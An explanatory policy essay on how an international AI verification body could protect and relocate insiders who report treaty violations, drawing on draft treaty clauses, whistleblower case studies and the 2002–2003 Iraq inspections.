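# Relocating insiders who report to an international AI verification body

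## Why an AI inspectorate might have to move people across borders

An international agreement to limit AI development would need a way to check whether its members comply. Arms control treaties have usually relied on inspectors, who are sometimes sent by the rival state. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, under the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of nuclear missiles. Other treaties use a standing organization. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material stays civilian, carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. A *verification body* for AI, which does not exist yet, would be an international organization similar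 to the IAEA and would check whether states and companies comply with an AI agreement.

An AI inspectorate would depend partly on *reporting insiders*, meaning employees, contractors or officials who give it information about a violation. Some of them could not safely stay in their *home state*, the state whose violation they report, because it may retaliate. They would need *relocation*, which is a move to another country, usually with family, with legal status and support after they arrive. Relocation is difficult mainly because an international organization has no territory of its own, so it needs a *host state* to admit these people and give them lawful residence.

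### What inspectors could see, and what they would miss

A training run is the long computation in which a model acquires its abilities, and the largest runs use many thousands of specialized chips. An agreement would probably cap the computing power allowed for any one run. The body would then look for runs above the cap, data centres that a state had failed to declare, and chips that someone had kept out of the records.

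Chips are sensible to monitor because they are physical objects, unlike data and algorithms, and because AI work on other hardware is far less efficient. Harack, Trager and colleagues build their verification schemes around chips in *Verification for International AI Governance*, and are much less hopeful about monitoring from outside. Satellite images and intelligence work can show one state broadly what another is doing, such as how much it is investing in power supply and computing, but they do not reliably show what the computers are computing. Harack and colleagues also make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that developers will be able to spread one large training run over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, so a cheat would not need to hide a single enormous building.

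Site visits help, but a rack of chips is usually harder to assess than a chemical weapon. Sarin, for example, has no civilian use. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that the same cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, so inspectors have to judge whether a capability is dangerous rather than test for a substance. The people who run the cluster know what it is for. They also know whether three small computing jobs in three cities are parts of one larger job, whether somebody prepared a second set of logs for the visit, and where any missing chips went.

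How much an inspectorate needs insiders depends on how good technical verification becomes. Harack and colleagues judge that rules about data-centre computations can't be verified today, but probably could be after a few years of serious work, with verification hardware inside the data centres and a jointly checked facility to process the results. If that succeeds, insiders at declared sites will have less to add. But an undeclared site would have none of this hardware, and someone would first have to discover it. Insiders' reports also have limits, because most insiders see only part of a project, some misunderstand it, and a few will lie.

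Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a new treaty organization with three layers: a monitoring network (power-grid data, chip exports, patterns of cloud use), on-site inspections, and a right to inspect that unusual computing activity would trigger automatically. They want the automatic trigger because states have historically declined to demand inspections of suspects backed by a great power. The proposal does not include a channel for employees to report violations. A credible tip would ease the same problem, because the organization could act on it without waiting for a government to make the accusation.

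### Where things stand in late 2026

The politics are unfavourable to an international AI inspectorate for now. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Trump opposed global regulation of AI while President Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues recommend that governments begin with bilateral oversight of AI laboratories and treat an international inspectorate as a long-term aim.

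The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for reporting incidents to each other, but neither government's wording, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions inspection. Two American companies have voluntarily given outside evaluators access, and each picks its own evaluators. Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, what Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access", and OpenAI announced a narrower programme with four organizations in November.

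### What a reporting insider risks

Dismissal is the mildest risk and the best documented. In early October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers whom it suspected of leaking information about its model designs to an outside researcher. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their messages with the outsider to disappear. The company dismissed them a week later. OpenAI says they broke clear rules on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that one of them, Jasmine Wang, was worried that employees "will be too afraid to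 tell the auditors what's really going on".

A state can punish an insider much more severely than an employer can. Governments commonly treat the disclosure of military or strategic secrets as a crime, and some pursue the person abroad. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear plant near Dimona, described the country's weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents lured him from London to Rome, seized him there and took him to Israel, where a court sentenced him to eighteen years in prison. Sergei Skripal, a Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, was living in the English city of Salisbury in 2018 when attackers poisoned him and his visiting daughter with a nerve agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denies it. Both men had disclosed military secrets, and it is uncertain whether governments would go as far to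 punish someone who disclosed an AI training run.

There is better evidence that at least one government already regards AI staff as too important to lose. China has begun to require leading AI professionals at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get official approval before they travel abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Authorities also reportedly barred two co-founders of the AI company Manus from leaving while they investigated its sale to Meta. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) describes new rules that let officials stop engineers, founders and specialists from leaving in some circumstances. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026) relays, in Ukrainian, a Bloomberg report that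 by late September the approval requirement extended to the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, even for short trips. These measures aim to keep technology and talent in the country, and nothing in the reporting connects them with whistleblowing, but they would still obstruct a reporting insider who needed to leave. A rule on relatives also lets the state withhold permission to travel from the family of anyone who has already left.

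Employment law offers little protection against most of this. It typically lets a dismissed worker sue the employer for reinstatement or money in the state where the job was. That can work well when a company has cheated and its government wants to know. But if the government ordered the cheating, the worker would have to ask its courts for protection from its own prosecutors. An employer cannot lift an exit ban, because the state imposes it. Employment law also does not protect the worker's mother, who is not an employee, and a labour court cannot stop an attack in another country.

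### One family, step by step

Irena is an invented engineer who schedules jobs on computing clusters for an AI company. Her country has signed an AI agreement and has travel rules like China's. The company has declared three data centres, each running jobs below the agreement's cap. Irena notices that all three exchange model updates every night with a fourth, undeclared site. The four sites are training one model in a run well above the cap, and the ministry responsible for the declaration knows it. Eleven people can see the full schedule. Irena's husband is a schoolteacher, their children are fourteen and six, and her mother lives nearby and does not want to move.

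She first needs *safe contact*, a way to reach the body that neither her employer nor her government can observe. An encrypted channel is part of this, but the OpenAI case shows that precautions can attract suspicion once someone has the phone. Private interviews with many employees during routine inspections might protect her better, because speaking to an inspector would not single her out. Current practice falls short of this. Under OpenAI's programme, one of the assessors, Apollo Research, must involve the company before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without pre-approval, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). METR has asked AI developers to allow private staff interviews, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety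 push*. A verification body could set up its own channels, provided the agreement gave its inspectors access to staff.

The next step is *threat assessment*. The body's staff have to work out whether Irena is telling the truth. A state could have sent her to feed the body false information or to learn how its protection works, or she could be inventing a story for her own benefit. The staff also have to estimate how quickly her government would identify her. With eleven people on the list, an inspection team that drove straight to the fourth site might expose her within days. Visiting several other places first could delay this. If the body can use her information without pointing to her, the best outcome is that she stays where she is and nobody ever learns her name. Relocation disrupts a family so badly that it makes sense only when secrecy has failed or is about to. The body can make this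 assessment itself, though national intelligence services will usually know more about how her government hunts for leaks.

If secrecy is failing, *exit* is the step the body controls least. Irena needs permission to travel, and her husband and children might too. A conference abroad could explain her absence but would hardly explain why her six-year-old was away too. Unless the agreement requires her government to let people leave, the family must find a pretext, travel separately or leave illegally, possibly with another state's covert help. They also need a country willing to admit them, and airlines generally refuse passengers without entry papers.

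*Temporary refuge* means somewhere safe to stay for the weeks or months before the family's future is settled. The body can rent them a flat, but the state where the flat is must provide police protection and decide what happens if Irena's government charges her with stealing trade secrets and requests her extradition. *Non-refoulement*, the rule against returning people to a country where they face persecution or torture, would give the family some protection, but it does not oblige the host state or any other to give them a permanent home.

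That requires *lawful residence*, with the right to work, attend school and see a doctor, on terms that a new government in the host state could not easily cancel. Only a state can grant it. The same is largely true of *documents*, which the family may need because Irena's government may cancel their passports and her husband cannot teach again without proof of his qualifications. A new identity is optional and requires the host state to alter its own registers. It would also end Irena's career, since she could no longer claim her past work, and it might not hide her, because specialists in a small field tend to recognize each other.

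*Income* is unusually hard to replace for people in AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that senior machine-learning engineers working on frontier AI earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million a year, while inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000. A verification body is unlikely to match such a salary, and AI companies may hesitate to hire someone known for disclosing an employer's secrets. The body could pay a living allowance for some years, or find donors to cover the cost so that the host state does not have to (a *cost-neutral arrangement*). The host state would still have to grant the right to work.

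*Long-term support* has no obvious end date. Skripal was attacked eight years after he reached Britain in a prisoner exchange. Irena's children will need schooling in a new language, her mother may be receiving visits from the police, and the family will need someone to call when a stranger appears outside the house. The body can hire people to do much of this work, but it cannot provide police protection, and because it depends on a treaty, it may close while the family still needs help.

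### Who would supply the state's powers

Some draft AI treaties make promises to people who report violations, but those promises leave open who would carry them out. The verification body could handle contact, assessment, money and much of the later support. Only a government can grant permission to enter and stay, residence and the right to work, provide police protection, and issue most official papers. Three designs combine the body's work with a government's, and they differ in cost, legal capacity and the ways they can fail.

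The verification body could run its own *protection unit*, whose staff would assess threats, move people and support them afterwards, asking states for help as each case requires. It could instead rely on *relocation agreements*, in which states agree, on a standing or case-by-case basis, to receive the people it refers and give them residence and papers. Or it could leave relocation to *intelligence resettlement*, in which a national intelligence service relocates people who have given it valuable information, using its own government's powers and choosing whom to take.

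## What draft AI treaties promise to people who report violations

One draft AI treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, promises asylum to people who report violations. The institute, a research group in Berkeley, wants governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at every cognitive task) until developers can build it safely. The promise is in the treaty's tenth article, which has two versions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes one, with a commentary. The other, *Article X*, is in a treaty text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The verification body is the Coalition Technical Body in the paper and the ISIA on the website. The passages on reporting insiders are almost identical, but the paper's version gives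 the United States and China special rights to information, which could endanger anyone who reports on either of them.

### Who gets protection, and from what

Both versions protect anyone who in good faith gives the verification body or a member state credible information about a violation, including a planned one. Employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers all qualify, as do relatives and close associates who helped or whom the report puts at risk. Irena, the invented engineer who found an undeclared fourth site, would qualify only after she passed on what she knew. This is a problem for someone who, before reporting, wants to know that her children can leave. It is also unclear who decides whether information is credible. An engineer who honestly misread a cluster schedule might have no protection despite acting in good faith.

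Member states must prohibit and prevent retaliation, which includes dismissal, blacklisting, criminal charges, imprisonment, violence and "restriction of movement". Companies cannot enforce confidentiality contracts against a protected report. The ban on restricting movement would prohibit a government from imposing an exit ban on Irena because she had reported. It would probably not cover a general travel-approval rule like China's, because a government that refused her permission before it knew of any report would not be retaliating.

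Retaliation violates the treaty, and so does revealing a protected person's identity without authorization. In the paper's version, an Executive Council decides how to respond. It can demand extra monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend measures up to military action against AI facilities. But the Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and needs consensus to order an inspection of a suspected site. If it also needs consensus to find a violation, either country could veto a finding that it had mistreated one of its own citizens.

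The verification body must keep secure channels that people can use anonymously, and it may reveal their names only when strictly necessary. But the paper's version also requires the Coalition Technical Body to give the United States and China all the information it receives or generates, and says the body "does not filter or withhold information" from them. On a literal reading, an American or Chinese engineer who reported to the body would be reporting to her own government. A lawyer could argue that the specific duty to protect identities overrides the general duty to share, but Scher and colleagues do not discuss the conflict in their commentary, and few engineers would want to risk their freedom on that argument. The website's *Article X* has no paragraph requiring this sharing, so it is clearly safer on this point.

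### The relocation clause, word by word

On the website, the one-sentence relocation clause begins "Parties shall offer asylum or humanitarian protection" to covered people and their families. It also requires safe-conduct travel documents and coordination of secure transit. This wording is stronger than that of the UN conventions on organized crime and corruption, which require states only to consider relocation agreements.

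The duty falls on "Parties", while some other duties in the same article fall on "each Party". A duty on states in general does not require any particular state to admit anyone. Irena's family could apply to ten governments, and each could reply that another was better placed to take them. The verification body runs the reporting channels but has no duty to relocate anyone, and the clause gives it no staff to move people, no money, and no power to assign a family to a host state.

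The paper's version drops "shall" and reads "Parties offer asylum". Treaty drafters normally write "shall" when they mean to bind a state. Scher and colleagues write most of their duties in the present tense, including the ban on retaliation, so they probably did not mean to weaken the asylum duty. Negotiators would still have to settle whether it is binding.

A state can also choose to grant humanitarian protection instead of asylum. Humanitarian protection is usually a lesser status and often temporary, and a new government may decline to renew it. Neither version of the clause sets a minimum stay or mentions work, schooling, income, police protection or a new identity. The clause would help Irena leave one country and enter another, but it leaves nearly everything after that to the host state.

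The article sets no quota, deadline or budget for relocation, though it does set numbers for inspections: a state must open a suspected site within 24 hours and accept up to 20 such inspections a year. The American laws that Scher and colleagues cite as precedents did set quotas. The CIA Act of 1949 allowed permanent residence for up to a hundred defectors and their immediate families a year, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union. Without a quota, no state can refuse people by claiming to have filled it, but officials usually need a number before they can plan housing or ask a parliament for money. Both laws also let one government admit people it wanted, and did not require it to admit everyone covered by a treaty.

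The number of households that would need to relocate might not be large. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff. If one in a hundred of them ever had to move, which is only a guess, that would be fifty households. Some of the roughly one million staff at hardware companies would add to this, though very few of them would know of a violation.

The draft has no vetting procedure either, beyond the requirement of good faith and credible information. Governments are unlikely to admit a foreign AI engineer unchecked, because she might be a planted informant. States would therefore do their own vetting, and the draft sets no deadline for it.

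The clause has no exception allowing refusal, even for security risks, so if every member turned Irena away, the members together would be in breach. It is much less clear that one member's refusal would be a breach. Both versions expressly list retaliation and the unauthorized disclosure of identities as violations, but neither sets a consequence for refusing asylum. Under the paper's dispute rules, only a member state can raise a complaint, so Irena would need a government to take up her case, and a government willing to do that could simply admit her.

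The clause has its strangest results when the home state is a member, as Irena's is. Read literally, it requires that state to offer asylum to its own citizen, although asylum means protection by another state. It also requires the state to help coordinate her secure transit. This could be valuable if her name were already public, since stopping her at the airport would then be an open breach. But if nobody has identified her yet, the verification body cannot ask her government for help without revealing who she is. Her government would probably also deny that she is a protected person and accuse her of stealing trade secrets, and the article does not appoint a neutral judge to decide. If her state had not joined the treaty, the clause could still cover her, because it protects people who report any activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction. Her government would then owe her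 nothing under the clause, and only the member states' promises would apply.

Scher and colleagues suggest using the 1951 Refugee Convention, but recognize that it may need an amendment or a supplementary agreement before AI whistleblowing counts as a ground for protection. The Convention covers people who fear persecution because of their race, religion, nationality, social group or political opinion. Irena could argue that her government treats her report as political dissent, but a court might see her case as an ordinary prosecution for disclosing secrets.

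### Asylum as an incentive, and the problem of contact

Other researchers on AI verification treat asylum mainly as a way to encourage reports. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, call for international cooperation to protect whistleblowers across borders but do not mention asylum in that passage. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, list asylum or refugee status as a possible incentive, along with staff training, safety culture and financial rewards. They are unsure whether any of these would work against a state that split a secret project into small compartments and staffed it with loyal people. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, puts whistleblowers first among eight ways to deal with covert projects and suggests in a single sentence that asylum guarantees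 could extend to the whistleblower's family. None of these passages specifies which state would admit the family or who would pay.

Baker and colleagues are much more specific about how an insider could make contact under surveillance. Encryption protects a message in transit but does not help an employee who is on camera or using a compromised computer. They propose that the inspected side regularly send relevant employees to a building secured by the verifier, perhaps an office near the company. If every visit lasts equally long, nobody outside can tell who reported something. The largest firms could not send everyone (the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC has around 100,000 employees), so they would send mainly the staff closest to the relevant work. The verifier would use publications, social media and questions about the job to check that the right people had come.

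During these interviews an employee could also review her employer's declarations about her own work, on a screen that neither side's representative can see. Irena would notice at once that the fourth site was missing. An employee who suspected nothing might also notice a discrepancy, so the method is useful even when few people know about the violation.

All of this requires the home state to cooperate with the visits and stay out of the interview room. Scher and colleagues would let the home state oversee interviews with researchers, to guard against misconduct by the interviewers, and Scher repeats the idea in 2026. That worry is reasonable, since an interviewer from a rival power might try to recruit the researcher or extract secrets. But Irena could hardly describe her ministry's false declaration with an official from her own government listening.

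Baker and colleagues address the same worry by limiting what a protected report may contain. The two sides would agree in advance that employees may describe a possible violation in general terms and suggest what to investigate, but may not hand over digital copies of models, data or code outside a system designed to keep them confidential. The two sides could also agree on the questions interviewers may ask, so a company could learn from its staff whether anyone had pressed them for trade secrets.

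Such limits would probably make relocation easier. A host state could admit Irena without appearing to acquire her employer's technology, and her government would have a weaker case for charging her with theft. But the limits would also leave her with less proof, making it harder to tell her from a fabricator. Someone who had copied a log file to convince the inspectors might lose all protection, depending on how the two sides defined data.

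### Whether a year would be enough

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate whistleblower programmes, which they would back with asylum guarantees, as highly feasible and ready in less than a year. The rating is weaker evidence about relocation than it appears, because "high" means that they know of no major technological hurdle, and their time estimates mostly reflect technical research. A programme that needs no new technology therefore does well on this scale almost automatically. They also assume that governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates.

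The hard parts of relocation are legal and political. With enough political will, one government could probably admit a few families within weeks, using discretion it already has. A standing guarantee would take longer, because several states would have to agree on who takes whom, change their immigration rules and set money aside. The one-year estimate is plausible for reporting channels and improvised rescues, but Scher and Thiergart give little reason to think that states could set up an asylum guarantee people could rely on in advance that quickly.

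### Thirty earlier whistleblowers

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) offers some evidence on how often people would need protection. Beri and Baker drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American advocacy group. They used interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about each case. The cases run from 1978 to 2020, and 73% took place in the United States.

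Between 57% and 67% of these people suffered retaliation, a range that reflects missing information in some cases. The retaliation was usually harassment or dismissal, but at least four of the thirty received death threats, three of them employees of private companies. At least 43% were troubled by fear of retaliation. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Four cases are too few to establish a rate, but they suggest that a verification body should not rely on secrecy alone.

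These figures are a rough guide at best. Beri and Baker sampled famous cases in which the person reported, so their sample leaves out people who stayed silent out of fear. Most of the thirty also lived in countries with working courts. Someone who exposes a secret government project in a harsher state probably faces more danger than these rates suggest.

Christoph Meili, one of the four who received death threats, did move abroad. He was a night guard at the Union Bank of Switzerland, and in January 1997 he discovered that the bank was about to shred old records that might bear on the assets of Holocaust victims. He gave some of them to a Jewish organization. Swiss authorities investigated him for breaching bank secrecy, and he left for the United States with his wife and children. That July, Congress passed a special law to give the family permanent residence. Meili had powerful supporters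 because American politicians were pressing Swiss banks over Holocaust-era assets at the time, and an AI engineer could not count on similar support.

Beri and Baker recommend witness protection for whistleblowers who face threats of violence, and S visas for those in other countries. The S visa is an American visa for witnesses and informants in criminal and terrorism cases. A law enforcement agency has to sponsor the applicant, and the law allows at most 250 a year, not counting relatives. Irena could get one only if American investigators wanted her information, and the visa would be of little use to someone reporting on the United States.

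Between 20% and 33% of the whistleblowers had been complicit in the wrongdoing. The share could well be higher under an AI treaty, because the people who know most about a secret training run are the ones running it. The draft's relocation clause does not mention people who took part in the violation, and another article requires member states to punish prohibited research. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that states explore treating the deliberate development of superintelligence at humanity's expense as a crime against humanity. The Refugee Convention excludes people if there are serious reasons to suspect them of such a crime. Without an exemption for people who come forward, this exclusion could bar some of the best-informed insiders from refugee status.

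## Iraq 2002–2003: inspectors with the power to take scientists abroad

Iraq is probably the closest precedent for the relocation clause in the draft AI treaty. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave two inspection bodies explicit authority to take scientists and their families out of the country for questioning. The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), under the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, looked for chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. The IAEA, under Mohamed ElBaradei, looked for nuclear weapons. Neither body took anyone abroad during the sixteen weeks of inspections, which ended on the eve of the American and British invasion.

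### What the Council authorized

The Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002. The full text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in 'Material Breach' of Disarmament Obligations* (2002). The resolution required Iraq to give inspectors private access to anyone they wanted to interview, and the inspectors could choose where and how. They could hold interviews inside or outside Iraq, "facilitate the travel of those interviewed and family members", and exclude Iraqi observers. Iraq also had to name everyone who had worked on its weapons programmes, and the Council asked other governments to suggest people to interview.

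The Security Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it bind a state without that state's agreement. Iraq therefore had no legal right to veto an interview abroad. Any failure to cooperate would count as a further "material breach" of its obligations, and the United States was openly preparing for war. An AI verification body would probably have weaker authority over the states it inspects, because most of its powers would come from a treaty they had chosen to join.

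But the resolution did not require any other state to admit an Iraqi scientist, even temporarily. As TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad* pointed out, it also gave no guidance on where the interviews would take place, how families would get out, or who would handle asylum requests. It did not define "family members." It forbade Iraq to threaten or harm UN and IAEA personnel but did not extend that protection to the scientists or to relatives who stayed behind. The draft AI treaty is better on this point because its ban on retaliation covers relatives.

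### Blix and the "defection agency"

American officials wanted the inspectors to use the new power quickly. In the inspections of 1991 to 1998, inspectors often had to question scientists with government "minders" in the room, and much of their best information came from defectors and foreign intelligence. The most famous defector was Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's military industries, who fled to Jordan in 1995. Squassoni (2003) calls the result an "intelligence windfall" in *Iraq*, a report for the US Congress. Kamel later went home on a promise of pardon. Gunmen killed him within days, and most Iraqi scientists must have heard about it.

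Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, argued that scientists would speak freely only if they and their families were somewhere safe from threats. Nadis writes in *Spiriting away scientists* that some other American officials favoured removing weapons experts by force if they would not leave voluntarily.

The United States could have approached the scientists through the CIA, but it preferred to use the UN. An unnamed American official explained why in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Wants Iraqi Scientists Questioned*: "Iraqi scientists are not going to go to the CIA." The official thought a scientist who did would be finished as an Iraqi, while one who talked to the UN could still claim not to have betrayed the country. An AI engineer who believed in an AI agreement but did not want to help a rival power might well feel the same, which matters in deciding who should run relocation.

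Blix accepted part of the American case. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, November 2002 to January 2003* summarizes a press conference on 15 November at which he called defectors a very important source and said he understood the need for interviews abroad. But he questioned whether taking people out would be practical if the Iraqi government would not allow it. On 6 December he told reporters more bluntly, "We are not going to abduct anybody," and added that his team was not "serving as a defection agency".

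The argument behind the phrase is that a body which depends on a state's cooperation cannot also recruit defectors from it. UNMOVIC depended on Iraq every day for escorts, aircraft fuel, office space and security, which Iraq supplied under the practical terms annexed to the resolution. Iraq could have obstructed the inspectors in many small ways that nobody would have called a material breach. If UNMOVIC had started to solicit defections, Iraqi officials would have treated every request for an interview as a recruitment attempt.

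Blix also had to repair the inspectors' reputation for independence. Iraq had accused the earlier inspectors of gathering intelligence for American air strikes, and Squassoni notes that some of these claims turned out to be true. In its *Observations and Lessons Learned*, UNMOVIC later concluded that an inspectorate must both be and look independent, and that it relies on the inspected state's cooperation even with military backing. Delivering Iraqi scientists to Washington would have made UNMOVIC look much less independent.

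This is a good argument against soliciting defections, but a weak one against helping people who ask for protection. Inspectors can refuse to recruit anyone and still have somewhere to send a scientist who will talk only if his children are safe. Charles Duelfer, deputy head of the earlier inspectorate, wanted the UN to offer a safe haven to people who needed one before they could tell the truth. Squassoni quotes his claim that with 100 green cards (US permanent residence permits), his inspectors "could have quickly accounted for the weapons programs". Nobody tested this claim, and it is probably too optimistic, because a family with green cards would still have had to get past Iraqi border guards.

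Squassoni also describes a dispute over who should handle defectors. Critics of the UN thought its inspectors lacked experience in debriefing defectors and could not resettle them. Supporters replied that inspectors knew the weapons programmes well enough to judge which defectors had useful information. Both sides could be right, and an AI inspectorate's staff would likewise be better at judging the value of insiders' information than at debriefing or resettling them.

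### Finding somewhere for them to go

ElBaradei was more willing than Blix to interview scientists abroad, but he said in December that he would do so only if they had either asylum or a guarantee of safety when they went home. No outsider could guarantee a safe return, because that depended on how Iraq treated them, so in practice he needed an asylum offer for everyone who left.

The Gulf News' *Inspectors press U.S. on asylum for scientists* reports that, shortly before Christmas, the inspectors asked the United States to guarantee asylum to any Iraqi they interviewed abroad and, if the interviewee wished, to the whole family. The Bush administration was urging the inspectors to hold these interviews but had not decided whether to take the interviewees in. A European diplomat thought the United States should accept the consequences because it was the only country pushing the idea.

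According to a UN official, the inspectors most feared that they would fly a scientist out, he would repeat the government's official line, and Washington would refuse him asylum because he had told it nothing new. The inspectors would then have to decide whether to send him and his family back to Iraq, where the official expected they would "most probably" be killed or harmed.

Cyprus was the obvious venue for the interviews, because UNMOVIC had an office there and a daily flight between Larnaca and Baghdad. Officials also considered Jordan and Turkey, although British sources told the Mail & Guardian that there was a problem with Iraq's neighbours. Officials also wondered whether Cyprus would issue 42 visas so that one scientist could bring his extended family. The United States later wanted to begin with about two dozen scientists, which would have required about a thousand visas if every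 family were that large.

Cyprus agreed to host the interviews but refused to grant asylum, TIME reported, while Britain and the United States had offered to take people. Splitting temporary refuge and lawful residence between states is sensible, since a small state near the border can offer a safe meeting place more easily than permanent homes. But it is safe only if the second state has firmly committed to taking people before the first family leaves. Without that commitment, Cyprus could have been left with people it had refused to keep and could not lawfully send back to danger.

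The United States made a firmer commitment on 10 January 2003, nine weeks after the resolution. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Vows to Give Asylum to Key Iraqis*, it promised the UN that it would permanently resettle scientists who provided information on Iraq's secret weapons programmes, and said some relatives might also receive asylum. The United States also gave the inspectors a list of 80 to 100 key scientists and pressed Blix to begin inviting people to Cyprus as early as the following week. American officials estimated that 18,000 people had worked on the weapons programmes and that about 500 might have significant information.

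This promise did not resolve the UN official's worry, because it depended on what the scientist disclosed. Washington might have decided that it owed nothing to someone who truthfully said that the programmes had ended, since he would have revealed no secret programme. These terms gave scientists a reason to invent one. The Iraqi exile known as Curveball had already told German intelligence about mobile weapons laboratories that he had made up. The promise also left open how many relatives it covered, although officials said that concern about extended families was one reason for Blix's reluctance.

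It is less clear what Iraq would have allowed. On the day of the American promise, *Iraqi Scientists Staying Put* (2003) cited a Washington Post report that Iraq had effectively ruled out interviews abroad. But Squassoni writes that by the end of December Iraq had agreed to let scientists leave if they chose to. In February, according to the IAEA text of his statement, ElBaradei told the Security Council that Iraq had again committed to encouraging private interviews "both inside and outside of Iraq". These accounts may be compatible, because a government whose scientists fear it can safely give them permission to leave, expecting them to decline.

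### Fifty-four requests, fourteen interviews

Private interviews were hard to arrange even inside Iraq. By late January UNMOVIC had asked 13 people for one and had held none. UN News' *Planned interview with Iraqi cancelled as inspections continue, UN says* reports that one man came to the Al Hayat Hotel with an Iraqi official and insisted on having a witness. Another insisted on a witness the next day.

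People accepted private interviews only after the government changed its position. At talks in Baghdad on 19 and 20 January, Iraqi officials agreed to "encourage" people to accept them. Three people who had previously refused changed their minds just before Blix returned in February, according to UNMOVIC's *The Results In Terms Of Disarmament Have Been Very Limited So Far* (2003). On 7 March Blix told the Security Council that 10 of the 38 people asked so far had accepted UNMOVIC's terms, seven of them in the previous week. The website Al-Bab reproduces that part of his statement.

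By the end of the inspections, UNMOVIC had requested 54 private interviews and held 14, according to Arms Control Today's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. Five took place in February and nine in March, according to Squassoni. Several others did not take place because UNMOVIC refused the interviewee's conditions. In March, for example, UNMOVIC did not go ahead with an interview because the chemical researcher insisted on a tape recording.

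The IAEA was more flexible. It interviewed 17 people at places it had chosen. At first they refused to talk without an Iraqi observer, then they agreed to meet the inspectors alone but wanted to tape the conversation, and finally two accepted a private interview without a tape. The interviewees kept the recordings, which could protect them by proving to the security services that they had revealed nothing, but also gave them a strong reason to reveal nothing. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the IAEA still found that most of the interviews helped it significantly to understand Iraq's nuclear capabilities. Interviews under imperfect conditions were therefore worth holding, at least in the nuclear field, where the inspectors already knew the programme well and could check much of what they heard.

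Neither UNMOVIC nor the IAEA ever used its right to hold interviews outside Iraq, as Squassoni confirmed in an October 2003 update. UNMOVIC reported on 28 February 2003 that it was still "examining the practical modalities" of interviews abroad. On 7 March Blix said he intended to request some "shortly", but UNMOVIC carried out its last inspections ten days later. The IAEA settled the arrangements for such interviews before inspections stopped, but too late to hold any.

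### A visa bill that never became law

In 2002 the Senate passed a bill to let the United States admit more Iraqi scientists, but the House of Representatives did not act on it. Senators tried again in January 2003 with the *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (U.S. Congress, 2003). It would have admitted up to 500 people who had worked on Iraq's weapons programmes and held "critical and reliable information" about them. Spouses, children, parents and other relatives could have come too, without counting towards the limit.

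The law required applicants to give their information to the United States, so telling only the UN inspectors would not have been enough. Applicants also had to report their whereabouts and activities, and to give up most of their rights to contest deportation until they became permanent residents. The attorney general would have decided who qualified, and no court could have reviewed the decision. A scientist who relied on this law would have depended on the US government instead of Iraq's, though the US government was much less likely to kill him.

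The Senate passed the bill on 20 March 2003, two days after the inspectors left Iraq and one day after the war began. In the debate, published in the Congressional Record as *Iraqi Scientists Immigration Act of 2003* (2003), Senator Patrick Leahy said the bill "could not be more timely" and urged the House to pass it without delay. The House never passed it, so it did not become law.

The bill's failure probably kept nobody out. An administration official told the Los Angeles Times that the government already had several legal ways to give the scientists permanent residence. The CIA Act's yearly quota alone would have covered the two dozen scientists on the first American invitation list. A published law with 500 places might still have been useful as a signal, since a scientist in Baghdad could not know what American officials were privately prepared to do.

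### Why nobody left

The inspectors did not formally invite any scientists abroad, so the scientists never had the chance to refuse. An explanation of why none went must therefore cover the inspectors' delay as well as the scientists' fear.

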